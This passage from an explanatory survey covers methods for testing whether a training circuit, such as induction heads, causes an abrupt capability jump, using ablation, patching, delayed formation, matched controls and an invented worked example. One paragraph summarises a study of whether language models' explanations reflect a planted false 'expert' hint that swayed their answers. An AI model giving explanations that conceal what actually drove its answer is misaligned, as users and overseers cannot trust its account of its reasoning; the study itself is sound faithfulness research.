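The simplest test is to save more checkpoints around the change and see whether it spreads out. In the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart, so most of the rise took no more than about 2 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues' entire window was only slightly longer, so the Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show the shape of a change that short. In their own training runs at 160 million parameters, Baherwani and colleagues tested for abilities every ten steps, so much finer measurements are practical.

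Researchers should also measure single prompts, since averages can hide abrupt changes. Baherwani and colleagues found that the jump came at different training steps for different copying prompts in the same Pythia model. They speculate that the model suddenly learns how to copy but learns when to copy at different rates.

The internal measure also needs to avoid thresholds, which can distort it as they do benchmark scores. The number of heads with prefix-matching scores above 0.5 can go from zero to four within a few hundred steps because four slowly rising scores cross 0.5 at about the same time. The scores themselves, or the heads' contributions to the correct logit, would show the slow rise. If a competing mechanism is present, as in grokking, researchers need to track its strength too.

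Continuous measures sometimes reveal a fast internal change. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the entropy of each head's attention in their linear-map task. Entropy is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. As the loss on one output bit dropped between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of the two heads responsible fell sharply. This fall in entropy is much better evidence of an abrupt internal change than the loss curve alone.

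Partial installation tests something different, namely how the ability responds to a circuit that is only partly formed. An experimenter takes the checkpoint before the jump and replaces each relevant head's attention pattern with a mixture:

(1 − λ) × earlier pattern + λ × later pattern,

raising λ from 0 to 1 and recording the logit difference at each value. A mixture of attention patterns still sums to 1, so it is a pattern the head could have produced. Mixing two checkpoints' weights is riskier, because the halfway point may be a network that works worse than either.

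If the logit difference rises in proportion to λ, half of the change in attention gives half of the improvement. In that case, a jump in the logit difference during training must have come from a quick change in attention. If the logit difference barely changes until λ reaches 0.9, the ability needs a nearly complete circuit, and even slow growth of the circuit would end in a jump. In both cases, the outcome must be measured on a continuous scale, because accuracy on a single prompt always flips at some value of λ.

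Nobody seems to have run exactly this test on a language-model jump. Baherwani and colleagues came closest. They found that patching more heads closed more of the gap between checkpoints, which suggests a graded response. But they varied the number of heads and installed each pattern in full, so their result does not show how the model would respond if every head were half-formed.

### When "discrete" is the right word

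Barez and colleagues describe three signs that together make a structure a strong candidate for a discrete, specialised mechanism: a transition during training, a jump between model sizes, and clusters of different solutions across seeds. These signs are not independent. If runs fall into two clusters and the share of successful runs rises with model size, that alone will often produce a jump between sizes. All three signs can also be observed in behaviour alone, so they are more useful for deciding where to look for a discrete mechanism than for establishing that one exists.

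Calling the change "discrete" is a stronger claim than calling it "abrupt". It implies that the mechanism is either present or absent, and that intermediate forms are unstable or useless. Justifying the claim requires showing that a continuous measure of the circuit stays near one of two levels, both across seeds and within each run, and that the transition between them remains short when checkpoints are closer together. The circuit should have little effect on the logits until it is nearly complete. Runs should also fall into the same two groups when sorted by ability as when sorted by the circuit measure.

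Modular addition does not meet this standard, because the rotation circuit existed at intermediate strengths for about 8,000 epochs. Grammar learning in the six-layer models comes closer in behaviour, with runs at zero or 100 per cent, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* did not examine the circuits behind the two rules. Induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' small models over about 2.5 billion tokens, a window that includes many checkpoints. That is abrupt compared with the whole of training, but those checkpoints contain partly formed heads, so "abrupt" describes the change better than "discrete".

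## Combining the tests to exclude rival explanations

No single test rules out every rival explanation, but the tests have different weaknesses, so one test can often rule out an explanation that another leaves open. A hypothetical training run shows how the results fit together.

### One invented run, test by test

Suppose a training run lasts 140,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 100. At step 10,000, the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the correct answer on one kind of question. By step 10,600, that probability is 0.85. Over the same steps, a group of attention heads begins to raise the correct token's logit.

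The researchers first re-score the jump in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which do not flatten near 0 and 1 as probability does. The log-odds rose from −2.9 to +1.7 in those 600 steps, after rising by only 0.2 in the previous 5,000, so the network did start to improve faster. They then train the model with ten seeds. The jump comes between steps 6,000 and 15,000, depending on the seed, and the heads' contribution always rises within 200 steps of it.

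Next, they move the circuit, remove it and delay it:

| What the researchers do | Result |
|---|---|
| Install the later circuit at step 10,000 | Probability rises from 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Install the same number of random later heads at step 10,000 | Probability rises from 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Remove the circuit at step 10,000 | Probability stays at 0.05 |
| Remove the circuit at step 10,600 | Probability falls from 0.85 to 0.15 |
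| Delay the circuit's formation by 2,000 steps | The jump comes 1,900 steps later |

Installing the circuit recovers (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.60 / 0.80, or 75 per cent of the jump. Removing it eliminates (0.85 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 0.70 / 0.80, or 88 per cent of the jump.

These two shares add up to more than 160 per cent because both measure the contribution of the same circuit. Suppose the circuit adds 3.5 to the log-odds, and everything else that changed in those 600 steps adds 1.2. Starting from −2.9, the circuit alone brings the log-odds to about 0.6, everything else alone brings them to −1.7, and both together bring them to about 1.8. Converted to probabilities, these figures match the results in the table to within 0.02. In log-odds, the circuit then accounts for about 74 per cent of the jump and everything else for 26 per cent. On the same scale, installing the circuit recovers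 76 per cent of the jump and removing it loses 74 per cent, so the gap between 75 and 88 per cent comes mostly from the probability scale. If a gap remained in log-odds, it would suggest that the circuit and the other changes depend on each other or have overlapping effects.

The percentage lost also depends on what the researchers compare the loss with. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the fraction of the model's whole performance that disappears when the circuit is removed. Here that is 1 − 0.15/0.85, or 82 per cent. It is lower than 88 per cent because the whole performance includes the 0.05 that the model had before the jump.

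For the delay test, the researchers start three continuations from step 9,500 with the same data in the same order. The first is unaltered. In the second, a penalty holds the circuit back. In the third, an equally strong penalty acts on unrelated heads and moves the jump by less than 100 steps. A delay of 2,000 steps differs from one of 1,900 by only a single checkpoint, so the difference means little. The probability in the delayed run at step 10,600, when the unaltered run has reached 0.85, is more useful. If it is 0.13, holding back the circuit has reduced the probability by 0.72, which is 90 per cent of the 0.80 jump. This comes closest to the comparison in the transition claim, because the rest of the network trained without the circuit.

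Together, these results support the claim that the circuit's formation produced most of this jump at the time it happened. They don't show that it produced the whole jump, because something else raised the probability to 0.13 without the circuit. The results apply only to this architecture and size.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the in-context learning score moved in the same direction as the induction heads when the data changed. This is weaker evidence than if they had moved by the same amount.

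### What each rival would have produced

The table shows how the invented run would have differed under each rival explanation. The last column assumes that the researchers only matched the timing and removed the circuit.

| Rival | What it would have produced instead | Test that best separates it | With timing and ablation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric threshold | Log-odds climb steadily from long before step 10,000, and only a pass-or-fail score jumps | Re-scoring | Survives |
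| Common cause | The circuit forms 2,000 steps late, but the jump still comes at about step 10,000 | Delaying the circuit | Survives, unless the circuit does nothing |
| Change following the jump | The probability is already near 0.85 when the circuit forms | Closely spaced checkpoints, with an ablation at each | Excluded, if the ablations cover the jump itself |
| Partial cause | The delayed run reaches, say, 0.45 on time, and 0.85 only when the circuit forms | Delaying the circuit and measuring at the usual time | Survives |
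| Gradual growth | The circuit's strength climbs over, say, 8,000 steps, and the other results may be unchanged | A continuous measure of the circuit at closely spaced checkpoints | Survives, if each curve gets only a single date |

The common cause is the hardest of these explanations to exclude. Suppose that at step 9,800 the network becomes able to combine heads in different layers, and that several circuits could then do the task. The circuit the researchers found forms first. As in the invented run, it forms at the time of the jump, removing it lowers the probability to 0.15, and installing it early raises the probability to 0.65. But if the researchers delay it, another circuit takes its place 100 steps later, and the jump is only 100 steps late. Only the delay test distinguishes this case from one in which the jump depended on that particular circuit.

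Ablation can also fail to rule out that the circuit was only a partial cause, because the finished network may rely on the circuit for work it would otherwise have learned to do elsewhere.

Gradual growth and a metric threshold differ from the other rival explanations because, even if either one is correct, the circuit may still have caused the whole gain.

### Controls that match the claim

The random heads in the invented run rule out the possibility that any well-trained heads would have helped, but not a bias in how the researchers chose the circuit. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much such a bias can matter. The study tests whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The cause was a sentence naming a wrong option as an expert's conclusion, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that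 option.

In the strongest case, a direction in one model's activations predicted which option the sentence had named, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Changing the activations along this direction affected the explanation more than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction the same way, that direction produced an effect 61 to 76 per cent as large. Most of the original effect therefore did not depend on which option the sentence named, and comparison with the random direction alone would not have shown this.

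The equivalent control for a jump would be to shuffle which answer counts as correct, rank the heads again by the same method, and install the top ones. If that raised the probability from 0.05 to 0.40, only 0.25 of the circuit's 0.60 gain would be specific to the ability. Eftekharizadeh proposes reading every result as the excess over a matched control. A result that fails its control leaves the causal claim "not established" rather than disproved, because the component may still act by a route the experiment did not cover.

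### How strong a claim the evidence allows

Olsson and colleagues graded their own claims in 2022. They separated the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning from the claim that they provide most of it, and graded each for three classes of model:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
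| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Each cell in the table gives the grade of the best single argument, so two medium arguments do not add up to a strong one. For large models, the best argument that induction heads provide most in-context learning is that the heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. Other arguments include examples of individual heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that copied repeated random tokens also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one. Olsson and colleagues grade these examples only as making the claim plausible. They label their last argument, that large models probably work as small ones do, an analogy.

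They worry most that other mechanisms that combine layers also contribute to the rise. Larger models have more heads and so more room for such mechanisms. If all of these form in the same window as induction heads, induction heads might account for less than half of the rise.

This grading is useful because it ties the strength of the evidence to the size of the claim and the kind of model, but it does not separate the different meanings of in-context learning. When later researchers stopped rewarding billion-parameter models for copying, the jump in the in-context learning score disappeared, but few-shot learning, the ability to learn new tasks from examples, still began at the usual time. The evidence for the "majority" claim is therefore now much stronger for the score than for few-shot learning.

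Few papers grade their claims so explicitly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of claims with the evidence behind them. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs:

- association, as when a circuit and an ability rise together;
- intervention, as when removing the circuit lowers the ability on average;
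- counterfactual, as when this particular run would not have jumped without the circuit.

In February 2026 they reported on 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent used wording that readers could take as a claim on a higher rung than the method supports. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because a paper reported an intervention and then referred to "the circuit", implying it was the only one. The rest, 12.4 per cent of all the claims, were two rungs too high. Papers on finding circuits had the highest average rate of such wording, 64 per cent.

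These figures describe wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against taking them as a sign that the findings are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation under human oversight, and seven language models then classified the claims again. Their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Treating common phrases such as "the circuit" as convention lowers the rate to 47 per cent. The coding rules also count "necessary" as too strong for an ablation, so a paper would count as overstating its case even if it used the word as Barez and colleagues do, who define their necessity score by ablation.

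An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support one causal explanation over its rivals. For example, researchers who use activation patching assume that the patch does not switch on a circuit the model was not using. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten prominent papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions. Eight relied, fully or partly, on measures such as the size of an ablation's effect without explaining why those measures single out the proposed mechanism.

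Lin and Liu report the same absence in a larger set of 30 papers, but this adds little because the two people who coded those papers read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not show a section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly stated its assumptions. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, although Lin and Liu chose its papers deliberately and a single person coded them.

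Their proposal, published in May 2026, does not depend on exact counts. They want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They borrow the practice from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally have to defend their assumptions openly. For the invented run, the list might read:

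1. The test questions measure the ability, and the researchers did not use them to choose the heads.
2. The penalty delays the jump only by delaying the circuit.
3. Installing the circuit does not activate some other mechanism.

The continuation with a penalty on unrelated heads tests the assumption about the penalty. If it had delayed the jump by 500 steps instead of fewer than 100, only about 1,400 steps of the 1,900-step delay would be due to the circuit. Readers can then judge the claim even if they doubt the assumption. Lin and Liu accept that such lists of assumptions could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to check that each assumption comes with a result that would count against it.

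### Whether a caused jump is also emergent

Researchers who find the cause of a jump often call the ability emergent, but that claim needs separate evidence. Krakauer and colleagues take their standard for emergence from the study of complex systems, where a property is emergent when a few large-scale quantities are enough to predict a system's behaviour without its small-scale details. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows without tracking molecules.

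By this standard, a change can be emergent or abrupt without being both. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only when complete. Its last part would pass every causal test in the invented run, but they do not count the resulting jump as emergent. A language model could likewise become capable by learning the structure of its training text piece by piece, without forming a simpler internal description.

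To meet the standard set by Krakauer and colleagues, the researchers in the invented run would need to show that the circuit's state predicts the ability without further information about the weights. They could collect checkpoints from different seeds in which the circuit is equally strong. If the probability of a correct answer is close to 0.60 in all of them, the circuit's strength may be the kind of large-scale quantity the standard requires. If the probability ranges from 0.20 to 0.80, other details of the weights also affect the ability, even though the circuit caused most of the jump in each run.

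The same comparison helps researchers decide whether to make a claim about individual components or about a type of circuit. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues in which the overall mechanism stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the individual components changed. In such a case, a claim about a type of circuit could hold for all the runs, even though the specific neurons involved would be incidental to each run.

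### When the full set of tests costs too much

Many researchers lack the resources to run every test on a large model. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating explanations on five dimensions, including stability across seeds and causal validity, but acknowledge that this could be too expensive for large studies. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that indirect evidence is still worth reporting because other researchers can build on it, and they expected such evidence to become common in interpretability. Much of the later work on induction heads supports their argument, since it tested claims for which they had only partial evidence.

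Biderman and colleagues answer a related objection, that developers under pressure to release models cannot wait for a full science of training. They agree that quick fixes are often necessary but argue that partial knowledge is already useful, since a reliable forecast can help developers avoid a failed run and a change to training can prevent a harmful behaviour from developing.

They also give an example of how researchers can go wrong without evidence from training. Some neurons respond to only one class of input, such as one kind of object, and once seemed a promising way to understand a network. Later work found that these neurons harmed performance, and further work found that they were left over from early training. A researcher who looked only at the finished network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of how it worked.

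The tests also differ greatly in how much compute they need. Re-scoring, ablation and patching only require running saved checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues estimated how steeply the compute for ablation rises with model size, but their estimate is for removing every head in turn. Removing one chosen group takes a single pass over the test texts at each checkpoint, plus a few more for random groups. Crosbie and Shutova did this in a 20-billion-parameter model.

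Delaying the circuit takes more compute, but it does not require retraining the whole model. In the invented run, three continuations of 5,000 steps total 15,000 steps, or 11 per cent of the original training. Repeating this with four more seeds also requires training each of them up to the jump, which brings the total to about 113,000 steps, or 81 per cent of a full run. That is feasible for a small model but probably not for the largest ones.

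A reasonable compromise is to delay the circuit only in small models and run the tests that need less compute at every size. If the recovered and lost shares stay about the same as the models grow, the small-model result is better evidence about the large ones. If the recovered share falls, say from 75 to 30 per cent, other mechanisms probably account for more of the jump, as Olsson and colleagues feared might happen in larger models.
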